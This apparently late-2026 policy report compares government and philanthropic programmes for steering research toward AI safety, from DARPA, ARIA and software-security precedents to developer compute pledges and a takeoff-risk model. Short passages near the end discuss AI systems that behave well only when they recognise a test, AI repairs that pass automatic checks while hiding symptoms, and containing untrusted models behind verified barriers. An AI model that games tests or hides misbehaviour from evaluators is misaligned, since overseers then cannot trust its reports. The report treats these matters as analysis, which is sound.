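Large programmes also tend to end abruptly. Funding rose and fell quickly in all three of Stine's cases. A short burst of funding is fine for a moon landing, or for one-time costs such as secure data centres, but ongoing safety research would need steadier funding.

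*Manhattan project for aligned AI* describes a scenario in which leading scientists take the danger seriously only when AGI is months or a few years away, and a crash programme follows. Like the wartime programmes, it would depend on basic research others had already done.

### How DARPA differs

DARPA spreads its money over many projects rather than one mission. Its programme managers choose a problem, set goals and pay outside teams to work on it, typically for three to five years. They can stop funding a team that is making poor progress. DARPA pays mainly to show that an idea works. Other organisations then develop and use it, and the armed forces are often the eventual buyer.

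Suppose ten projects each cost $10 million in the first year and another $40 million to finish, and six of them will fail. Funding all ten to the end costs $500 million. If a manager can spot the six failures after a year, the cost falls to $260 million with no loss of results. This works well for security tools, because an outside team can test them by attacking them. In alignment, a manager may not be able to tell after a year which projects are failing, and might stop the best one because its early results look dull.

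DARPA credits its approach with contributions to the internet, stealth aircraft and satellite navigation receivers, but these successes do not show how similar projects would have done with ordinary grants. There is little evidence from studies with a proper comparison group, so DARPA's record is a reason to try the model on AI safety but not to expect a particular return.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

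Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is trying a similar approach on a much smaller scale. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme running from mid-2024 to late 2027. Its total budget is worth about $79 million at the exchange rate that CNA used in October 2026, which is as much as DARPA spends in a week.

In a May 2026 document, the programme's director, Nora Ammann, writes that its original aim was to show that frontier AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields, such as balancing an electricity grid, with mathematical guarantees of safety (Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*). ARIA hoped this would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that verified its safety.

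In November 2025 ARIA cancelled a plan to give £18 million, almost a third of the budget, to a non-profit that would develop the necessary machine learning. David Dalrymple, then the director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models were improving faster than he had expected and would soon have many of the same abilities anyway. He already thought that probably none of the applicants would win, but it hadn't occurred to him that he could stop so close to the deadline until a colleague suggested it. The chief executive agreed.

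This is how the DARPA model is meant to work, and it probably saved ARIA from paying for something developers were about to build themselves. ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs. It also dropped a planned round of projects in fields such as energy and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann also says that an international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

ARIA is backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets include software that contains AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. The teams use formal verification. They write a precise specification of what a program must and must not do, and AI systems help them prove that the code meets this specification in every case. A small trusted program checks the proof. Because the proof must cover every case, an AI system cannot cheat by handling only some of them,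 as it can on an ordinary test.

*ARIA's latest call for Safeguarded AI* opened in September 2026. It asks teams to work in eight-week cycles, after which a separate partner attacks what they have built. Each team can receive £2.5–3.5 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

A proof shows only that a program matches the description of what it should do, and Ammann expects people to spend more of their effort checking those descriptions. An engineer can describe precisely which messages a firewall should block, but nobody can yet describe "does not deceive its users" that precisely. The programme has therefore become much more useful for defensive AI tools than for alignment.

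ARIA offers to help its teams get their software into use, but it has no built-in buyer like the American armed forces. The British government could become one. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* describes a £180 million scheme that makes the state an early customer for British AI companies, although its first two contracts, in December 2026, were for battlefield software and cheaper computing.

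## Government efforts to improve software security

Software security is probably the closest precedent for steering AI toward safety. Private companies build most software, the technology changes quickly, and buyers can rarely tell a secure product from an insecure one. Governments have tried to make software more secure since the early 1970s, so several of their attempts are old enough to judge.

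### The Orange Book

By the late 1960s, American military computers could serve many users at once, including people without clearance to see the secrets stored on them. An expert panel estimated in 1972 that the lack of secure shared computers cost about $100 million a year. The Defense Department first paid contractors to build secure operating systems, the software that runs a computer's other programs. In the late 1970s it decided to let companies develop secure products themselves, while it wrote security standards and evaluated the products against them. It published the standards in 1983, in a book with an orange cover, and revised them in 1985.

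The evaluators expected companies to start with class C2, then add class B1 features and move up as demand grew. Few did, and Lipner (2015) explains why in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*. He reviewed the standards before publication and later led Microsoft's work on secure software development.

| Class | What the system had to do | Evaluations completed, 1984–98 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 and C2 | Let users control who could open their files; C2 also kept security records | 33 |
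| B1 | Label files by secrecy and enforce the labels | 28 |
| B2, B3 and A1 | The same, with increasingly rigorous design, up to a mathematically verified one | 15 |

Some products account for several evaluations, because companies submitted new versions.

Few customers wanted the higher security classes. From B1 upwards, the computer stops secret information from reaching people without the right clearance, even if a user wants to share it. Commercial customers had no use for this. When the Naval Research Laboratory tried it with military email, the system was almost unusable. The government did not buy enough high-security systems to make up for the lack of commercial demand. Digital Equipment Corporation cancelled its high-security evaluation in 1990 for lack of a market, and IBM gave away its B2 system instead of continuing to sell it.

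Companies also struggled to predict what evaluators would accept. A draft of the standards listed IBM's RACF security software as an example of a C2 product, but in 1984 the evaluators rated it only C1. The evaluators demanded design documents even for the lower classes, and companies hired people to write documents that their engineers never used.

A purchasing rule worked better. In 1987 the government told agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. Companies completed 24 evaluations across all classes between 1984 and 1991, and 52 between 1992 and 1998. Most large companies submitted their standard operating systems, so agencies would have found it hard to buy one that had not been evaluated.

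Certifying more products did not improve security. By the late 1990s, independent researchers were finding flaws in many commercial products, and evaluated products did no better than others. In 2014 the American successors to the original evaluators decided that broad evaluations of operating systems weren't worth their cost. Lipner accepts that the Orange Book made companies take security more seriously, but he thinks its costs probably outweighed its benefits.

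### Mathematically verified software

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) tried to make a small amount of code much more secure. DARPA's *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems* describes a "clean-slate" approach, in which researchers would generate new software from a precise mathematical specification. The researchers worked on vehicles, including a small drone and a Boeing helicopter.

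The programme had an unusually clear test. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that outside experts first spent six weeks attacking the original vehicles, found serious flaws in all of them and took control of the drone in flight. After researchers had replaced much of the drone's software, the experts spent another six weeks attacking it, with access to all the code and design documents, but could not break in remotely.

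In the next, harder test, researchers ran an ordinary, unverified camera program alongside the verified software and gave the experts full control of the camera program's part of the computer. The experts destroyed the camera program but could not affect the flight controls. The safety pilot noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled with the new software.

The proofs were expensive. seL4, the small core of an operating system, prevented the camera program from interfering with the flight controls. A separate team spent two person-years designing and writing its roughly 10,000 lines of code, and another 11 proving them correct. At an assumed $200,000 per person-year, the proof cost $2.2 million, or $220 per line. Proving a million-line program correct would cost $220 million at that rate, so it makes sense to verify only the most critical parts.

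In its last phase, the programme studied how to use its methods in ground robots, ships and satellites. DARPA hoped that military agencies would then demand proofs in their contracts, and that suppliers would use their new skills to make civilian products such as pacemakers. Fisher, in *Formal Methods at Scale*, mentions a later defence law that required the Defense Department to study the methods, which is much weaker than requiring suppliers to use them. Suppliers would also have struggled to recruit, since there were fewer than 5,000 experts worldwide, according to a 2006 estimate.

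### DARPA's contests

DARPA has also used contests to automate security work. In the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016, computers attacked and defended specially written programs without human help. DARPA (2016) named Mayhem, a system from the company ForAllSecure, as the winner.

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) ran from 2023 to 2025. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and the teams' AI systems had to find and repair the flaws unaided. DARPA (2024) put the prize money at $29.5 million. Trail of Bits (2025), which came second, reported that each of the seven finalists received $2 million to improve its system.

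In the 2024 semifinal of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the competing systems found 37 per cent of the planted flaws and repaired 25 per cent. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that a year later they found 54 of 63 (86 per cent) and repaired 43 (68 per cent). The systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a repair. Some of the improvement probably came from better commercial AI models, which DARPA did not have to develop.

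DARPA gives the average cost as $152 per task, but finding a flaw and repairing it count as separate tasks. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending on computing and AI models in the final at $359,000. That is about $8,300 for each of the 43 repaired flaws, not counting the $14 million the finalists received to prepare. A single system would cost less to run, because the seven teams often worked on the same flaws.

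Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) found in *SoK* that a basic technique could solve about half of the contest's problems. The winning system pulled ahead mainly because it kept running after two of its closest rivals had stopped. The researchers, some from a university in the winning team, also gave two simpler AI systems the evidence for each flaw and asked them to repair it. Of the repairs that passed every automatic test, human reviewers judged 38 per cent of one system's and 46 per cent of the other's to be wrong. Some only hid the symptom, and others broke something else.

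The finalists had to release their code, but *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that more than six months after the contest the systems were still largely unusable outside the teams that built them. The code relied on the contest's cloud computers, which the organisers had shut down, and the winning system needed more than 20 of them. DARPA and its partner agency had added $1.4 million, equal to about 5 per cent of the prize money, to help teams put their technology into real software.

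Chin and colleagues then built a free framework for running the systems on other machines. The Open Source Security Foundation took it on in April 2026 (Diecks, 2026, *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*). Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that the winning team has since used the framework to find 25 flaws in 16 projects, and developers have repaired nine of them. Another finalist's system found 62 flaws in 26 projects, and developers have repaired 36.

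### Memory-safe languages

Another approach is to prevent a whole class of flaws. In older programming languages such as C and C++, a small mistake can let a program read or overwrite memory it should not access. Memory-safe languages such as Rust rule out most of these mistakes. Microsoft has attributed about 70 per cent of its security flaws to memory errors.

The American government has mostly relied on persuasion. The National Security Agency recommended memory-safe languages in 2022, and the White House did the same in 2024. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) asked software makers to publish plans for switching to these languages by the start of 2026, but its guidance was voluntary.

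The best evidence comes from Google, which began moving new Android code to memory-safe languages before this campaign. Google reports that memory errors fell from 76 per cent of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024, and below 20 per cent in 2025. The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the share did not fall just because other flaws became more common.

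Google achieved this without rewriting most of its old code. Engineers gradually find and repair the flaws in existing code, and Google estimates that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer memory flaws per line than new code. At that rate, the number of flaws halves roughly every two to three years, as long as nobody adds new ones. Google's engineers also spent about 25% less time reviewing changes written in Rust than those in C++, and had to reverse them about a quarter as often.

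Other projects have much further to go. CISA and its partners examined 172 important open-source projects in 2024 and found that 55 per cent of the code was in languages that are not memory-safe. The government's campaign may speed up the move to memory-safe languages, but it did not cause Android's early progress.

### When discovery outpaces repair

In October 2026, the British government announced AI funding that includes £130 million for cyber defence, about six times the AIxCC's prize money. Eastern Eye reports that £70 million will pay for a National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre, which will use AI to find flaws in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. The other £60 million is for a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to strengthen defences. Reid notes that the announcement came just after a worldwide rush to repair two critical flaws that AI had helped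 to find.

AI developers' own programmes suggest that finding software flaws will be easier than fixing them. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let selected organisations look for flaws with its model Claude Mythos Preview before attackers had similar tools. A month later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, report and repair them. The project later added about 150 organisations, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

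Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws it has reported to open-source projects. The table compares the May figures, which Openwall (2026) recorded, with the November figures from Anthropic (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known repairs | 97 | 629 |
| Share repaired | 6% | 12% |
| No known repair | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog of unrepaired flaws tripled even though the share repaired doubled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and developers repaired about three. At that repair rate, the backlog would take almost four years to clear even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. The backlog may be somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because Anthropic may not hear about every repair.

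Many open-source projects have few people to maintain them, and longform.social quotes Anthropic as saying that some maintainers asked it to report flaws more slowly. Much of the delay also comes before maintainers receive a report. VulnCheck, a security company, calculated that only 9.8 per cent of the findings from Anthropic's Project Glasswing had reached a maintainer after five months. The security expert Bruce Schneier is suspicious of the figures because Anthropic won't release the details (Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*).

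When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said it would use Daybreak, its defensive programme, to expand access and loosen the model's restrictions on security work. This could help defenders such as Hugging Face, which asked closed models for help during a cyberattack and was refused.

### What separated success from failure

None of these efforts has a proper comparison group, so any lessons are tentative. The clearest lesson is that people adopt security tools that take little time and money to use. Google's free OSS-Fuzz service feeds programs huge numbers of unusual inputs to see which cause a crash. By 2024 it had helped fix more than 11,000 flaws in over 1,200 open-source projects, according to Google (2024). Fisher and colleagues describe a similar success at Facebook, where a tool called Infer checks each proposed change to the code in under ten minutes. Infer proves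 far less than the HACMS methods do, but programmers use it routinely.

Government purchasing can create a market if the government follows through. The rule for C2 systems led to many more evaluations, while the higher classes had no comparable rule and attracted little interest. Contracts also need to require the right evidence of security. The HACMS test, in which outside experts spent six weeks trying to break in, would have been a better condition than the design documents the Orange Book required.

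Releasing the AIxCC systems openly let other researchers get them working again, but it wasn't enough to bring them into use. Funders should therefore expect to pay for maintaining and installing such systems as well as inventing them.

Repair also needs its own budget. If the British government spent £10 million of its £130 million on repair, it could hire 100 engineers at £100,000 each. If each engineer verified and repaired two flaws a week for 45 weeks, they would fix 9,000 in a year, about twice Glasswing's November backlog. That pace may be optimistic, but half of it would still clear the backlog in about a year.

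### Where alignment is different

Alignment researchers can borrow one idea from HACMS fairly directly, which is to run an untrusted model behind a small verified barrier, much as the drone ran its camera program. The barrier would stop the model from changing its own permissions or reaching other systems, but not from causing harm through outputs the developer allows, such as bad advice or code with subtle flaws.

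Alignment is much harder to verify than software security. An AIxCC system could prove that a flaw existed by producing an input that crashed the program, which anyone could then rerun. Misalignment may leave no such evidence, because a model might behave well whenever it recognises a test. If outside experts tried for six weeks to make a model misbehave and failed, developers would learn less than they did from the same test on the drone.

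Even in software, Zhang and colleagues found that many repairs that passed the automatic tests were wrong. Reviewers caught them by reading the code, which took two person-weeks. Nobody can yet read a model's weights that way, so developers could easily mistake a method that hides a symptom for one that fixes the cause. A software repair also usually changes a few lines, but training a model to stop doing one thing can change its behaviour in situations nobody thought to test.

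The Orange Book is therefore the most useful warning for alignment. If a government certified models as aligned using today's tests, developers would have a reason to pass those tests but little reason to pay for better ones.

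## How much research could be redirected

Grants, purchases and laws change research by influencing other people's decisions, whereas an AI developer can reassign its own staff and chips. Developers' past decisions therefore give some idea of how much research could move towards safety, although outsiders have not confirmed everything developers have announced.

### Promises and delivery

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites an early example. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) over four years. It dissolved the team responsible in May 2024, after both the team's leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes been short of computing power. Fortune magazine, citing unnamed sources, reported that the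 team never received anything close to the promised amount.

Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, safety's share of its computing power would have shrunk, because the promise covered only the chips OpenAI had in 2023. If a developer's computing power triples every year, a fifth of its 2023 stock is less than 1 per cent of what it has three years later.

Anthropic announced a different kind of shift on 30 November 2026. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train models or run them for users. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. The company also said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive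 models.

Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research its successors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay. He considered it substantial because the leading American developers are often only a few months apart.

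Transferring staff probably matters more than the delay, since six extra weeks make little difference to research that takes years. But Anthropic is the only source for all of these changes, and the number of staff doesn't show how much computing power they will have.

### Proposed targets

Some researchers want a much larger shift. Yoshua Bengio and others, in a 2024 *Science* article cited by Gan, called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. That target covers more than safety research, and budgets include salaries as well as chips. As a rough guide, raising safety's share of Anthropic's research compute from 6 per cent to a third would multiply the compute for safety by more than five and cut the compute for other research by 29 per cent.

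One option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) would require developers to use at least 70 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research. That would leave at most 5 per cent for capability research, so safety would get at least five sixths of the computing power used for research.

The safety minimum would start at about 5 per cent of compute, low enough to do little harm even if developers spent it all on capability research. Developers would have to publish the results and most of the code, so that auditors would not need to judge which research counts as safety. A developer that used this compute for capability research would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its rivals. However, the publishing requirement might stop researchers from testing safety methods on the developer's best models, because the code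 could reveal trade secrets.

### Gan's model

Gan calculates what such a shift might achieve and who should give up the computing power. In his model, a developer starts by using 45 per cent of its chips to serve customers, 50 per cent for capability research and 5 per cent for safety research. The model covers a "takeoff" from the point when AI can do all of the developer's coding to the point when it outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task. If the starting shares don't change, the takeoff lasts 18 months and there is a 75 per cent chance that people permanently lose control of AI.

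Three relationships produce most of the results:

speed of capability progress ∝ (capability compute)^0.5

growth of safety knowledge ∝ 0.5 + 0.5 × (s / 5%)^0.5

danger at a given level and speed of progress ∝ e^(−safety knowledge)

Because of the square root in the first relationship, halving capability research's share slows it only to 71 per cent of its original speed. The developer's stock of chips also doubles every six months, which makes up some of the loss, so the takeoff lasts 22 months instead of 18.

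In the second relationship, s is safety's share of all computing power. At the starting shares, half of the learning needs no dedicated compute because it comes from developers watching their models in use. Doubling safety's share from 5 to 10 per cent therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

Safety knowledge has a very large effect in the third relationship. At the starting shares, developers learn enough in eight months to halve the danger from any later model. Nobody has measured such a rate. Gan assumed that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 per cent, and chose the rate of learning to match. Those percentages come from the AI Futures Project's guess about the effect of a well-run system of risk limits.

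A regulator then chooses the shares that minimise the risk, subject to two limits. Customers may lose services worth at most 11.5 per cent of what they would have received during the takeoff, or about two months' worth. No stage of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake the developer.

| Policy | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Starting shares, with 5% for safety | 75.0% |
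| 14.8% for safety throughout, taken from customers | 57.7% |
| 25.8% for safety early on, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Safety's share adjusted in twelve stages | 51.0% |

Customers lose the same amount under each of the last three policies, so the improvement from 57.7 to 51.0 per cent comes entirely from timing. The twelve-stage policy starts with more than a third of all computing power in safety and returns to 5 per cent halfway through the development of capability. Knowledge gained early reduces the danger from every later model. Customers also lose less by giving up chips early, because models are less useful then.

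If customers can immediately use the chips that capability research no longer needs after the takeoff, they lose a lot when the takeoff is delayed, so safety research should take its chips from customers. If they can't, they lose less from a delay, and capability research should give up some chips too. With the smaller service budget in the table, taking chips from capability research as well lowers the risk by less than one percentage point under the twelve-stage policy.

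The extra safety compute should instead come from capability research if that research starts with more than 64 per cent of the chips, because each chip taken from it then causes less delay. Gan concludes that this applies to a developer like Anthropic. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73 per cent of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went on something other than serving paying customers. But that figure includes free users and internal use, so capability research's share could be below 64 per cent.

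The fall in risk from 75 to 51 per cent comes from a calibrated model and is not evidence of what extra safety compute would achieve. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, raising safety's share to 14.5 per cent reduces the risk only from 97.9 to 96.8 per cent. If the danger continues at full strength after the takeoff, the same change reduces the risk from 99.98 to 99.25 per cent. The model also has only one developer, which follows the regulator's rules and has no aims of its own.

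Gan's equations also give a rough estimate of how the AI Futures Project's minimum shares would affect the takeoff. Cutting capability research from 50 to 5 per cent of computing power would lengthen the takeoff from 18 months to about 33, a delay of about 15 months, which exceeds Gan's 12-month limit. The AI Futures Project assumes, however, that safety research would also advance capabilities, as much as spending another 5 per cent of computing power on capability research would. With that included, the takeoff would last about 28 months, and the delay of about 10 months would be within the limit.

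### An estimate for outside money

Gan's policies require control over a developer's chips. A charity or government with money to give needs a different calculation:

added safety work by time T = new money × (1 − crowding out) × (1 − share lost to higher pay) × f(T)

Here f(T) is the share of the eventual effect that has occurred by time T. The table shows the formula's estimate of how much work, valued at today's pay, would take effect by mid-2030 if $1 billion were committed to each field at the start of 2027. The estimates are this report's own, and several of the inputs are judgements rather than measurements.

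| Field and case | Crowding out | Lost to higher pay | Arrived by mid-2030 | Added safety work | Capability by-product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, low | 50% | 50% | 44% | $110m | $55m |
| Alignment, middle | 20% | 38% | 58% | $290m | $60m |
| Alignment, high | 0% | 25% | 83% | $620m | $30m |
| AI security, low | 70% | 38% | 58% | $110m | $10m |
| AI security, middle | 40% | 25% | 83% | $370m | $20m |
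| AI security, high | 10% | 13% | 97% | $760m | $0m |
| Defensive AI tools, low | 50% | 25% | 58% | $220m | $65m |
| Defensive AI tools, middle | 25% | 17% | 83% | $520m | $50m |
| Defensive AI tools, high | 0% | 8% | 97% | $890m | $0m |

We assume each field receives $1 billion in new money, about what Coefficient Giving plans to spend on all catastrophic risks in 2026. Using the same amount makes the fields easier to compare, but the money would be hardest to absorb in alignment.

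**Crowding out.** The low case for alignment assumes the funder mostly supports commercially useful work, and the high case assumes it avoids such work entirely.

Crowding out is probably worse in AI security. Anthropic fixed 18,000 flaws, which suggests that developers will pay for much of this work themselves. The high case covers defences against hostile states, which developers may be unable to build alone.

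The amount of research that could be redirected toward defensive AI tools depends on who uses them. A bank would probably have bought the tool anyway, but the volunteers who maintain open-source software would not have. The high estimate could exceed $1 billion if public money attracted private money, as it did in defence.

**Higher pay.** The estimate assumes that three quarters of the money in alignment and AI security goes to salaries, and half in defensive AI tools, which use more computing. It also assumes that a 1 per cent rise in pay attracts 0.5, 1 or 2 per cent more alignment researchers, depending on the case. The other two fields gain 1, 2 or 5 per cent, because they can recruit from the much larger software industry. If $1 billion arrived all at once, more of the alignment money would probably go to higher pay than the table shows.

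**Time.** The middle case for alignment uses an average lag of four years. The low case uses the same average but requires the work to happen in five successive steps, and the high case assumes that automated research cuts the lag to two years. For the other fields, the lag is four years in the low case, two in the middle case and one in the high case.

The three cases assume that each $1 of alignment work also produces 50, 20 or 5 cents' worth of capability research as a by-product. The AI Futures Project's assumption is equivalent to 20 cents, and Gan uses the same ratio when he tests the effect of a by-product, but neither figure was measured. For AI security, the estimate assumes 10, 5 and 0 cents, because protecting the file that holds a model does little to improve the model. For defensive AI tools, it assumes 30, 10 and 0 cents, because a system that repairs code well may also be better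 at writing it.

In the middle cases, $1 billion buys $290 million of alignment work by mid-2030, compared with $370 million of AI security and $520 million of defensive AI tools. More alignment work follows after that date, eventually bringing the total to about $500 million. The rest goes to higher pay or replaces money that others would have spent.

These totals measure the amount of work, not its value, so the table does not rank what to fund. A dollar of successful alignment research could prevent more harm than several dollars of software repair.

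The by-product also matters more than its size in dollars suggests. If offsetting each unit of capability progress again takes two units of safety work, and the grant draws nobody away from capability research, the by-product cancels 40 per cent of the gain in the middle case for alignment and all of it in the low case.

### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time from its low to its high value, while the others stay at their middle values.

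| Input changed | Alignment | AI security | Defensive AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowding out | $180–360m | $190–560m | $340–690m |
| Share lost to higher pay | $230–350m | $310–430m | $470–570m |
| Time lag | $220–410m | $260–440m | $360–600m |

Crowding out is the most important input for AI security and defensive AI tools. For alignment, it matters about as much as the time lag. It is also the input that a funder can influence most directly, by choosing projects that nobody else would pay for. A funder who cuts crowding out in AI security from 70 to 10 per cent gets three times as much work for the same money.

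The time lag matters more if the deadline is earlier. By March 2028, OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher, the middle cases give only $130 million of alignment work, $210 million of AI security and $290 million of defensive AI tools. Changing the lag alone could move the alignment figure to anywhere from about $10 million to $230 million.

### Funders and developers

A decision inside a company can redirect more people than a grant. The base of Resolution's grant would pay for 72 people under the earlier cost assumption. Anthropic's announcement covered more than 100, none of whom had to leave the company or learn to use its systems.

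The estimate for computing power is similar. At Anthropic's estimated 2026 spending, 1 per cent of its research compute costs roughly $100 million a year. Redirecting 3 per cent to safety for one year would therefore be worth about as much as the alignment work that $1 billion of outside funding delivers by mid-2030, provided the company had enough researchers to use the chips.

OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026. If a developer spending that much each year raised safety's share from 5 to 14.8 per cent, it would redirect about $4.9 billion a year to safety, more than two and a half times what charities expect to give in 2026.

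Unlike a grant that recruits people from universities, moving staff to safety research within a company can also slow capability progress, if most of them come from capability research.

But the manager who moves staff to safety research can move them back. Scripps News reports that Amodei called his company's delays costly, and Anthropic now has public shareholders who may object to more delays. Amodei supports slowing down, but KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes him as calling a full stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Outside researchers can keep working on a problem after a developer loses interest, and can publish results that embarrass the developer.

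Funders may therefore get more from changing developers' decisions than from paying for research directly. Suppose $10 million spent on independent audits and legal work might persuade Anthropic to move another 1 per cent of its research compute, worth $100 million, to safety for a year. In the middle case, $10 million in alignment grants eventually buys about $5 million of work. The audits and legal work would do better if their chance of success, which nobody has measured, were above 5 per cent.

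A legal minimum would be harder for managers to reverse and would also bind competitors. The AI Futures Project thinks the American government could already, with little preparation, require developers to slow down. Persuading a government to do so may be the hard part, and no grant can guarantee success.

### What would overturn the estimate

The most useful evidence would be several years of audited spending by developers, broken down by type of safety work. Suppose outside funding for a set of alignment problems rises by $1 billion, and developers spend $800 million less on the same problems than their earlier plans implied. Crowding out would then be 80 per cent, and the middle estimate for alignment would fall from $290 million to about $70 million. If developers spent more than planned, the $290 million estimate would be too low.

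Such records would have to be fairly accurate. Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version of their system for logging computing jobs is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because developers would have strong reasons to cheat. They think additional checks could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all computing power, the error could exceed safety's 5 per cent share at the start of Gan's model.

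Pay surveys would also help test the estimate's assumption about how much new funding goes to higher pay rather than more researchers. If new funding raised alignment researchers' pay by 10 per cent and their number by 30 per cent, much less of it would be going to higher pay than the middle case assumes. If it raised pay by 30 per cent and numbers by 5 per cent, even the low case would be too optimistic.

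The comparison between funders and developers depends on whether developers' shifts towards safety last. In mid-2027, Anthropic could publish the share of its research compute that goes to safety, measured the same way as the 6 per cent it reported for a week in July 2026. If the share is still about 6 per cent and most of the reassigned staff have returned to their old teams, outside grants will look considerably better.
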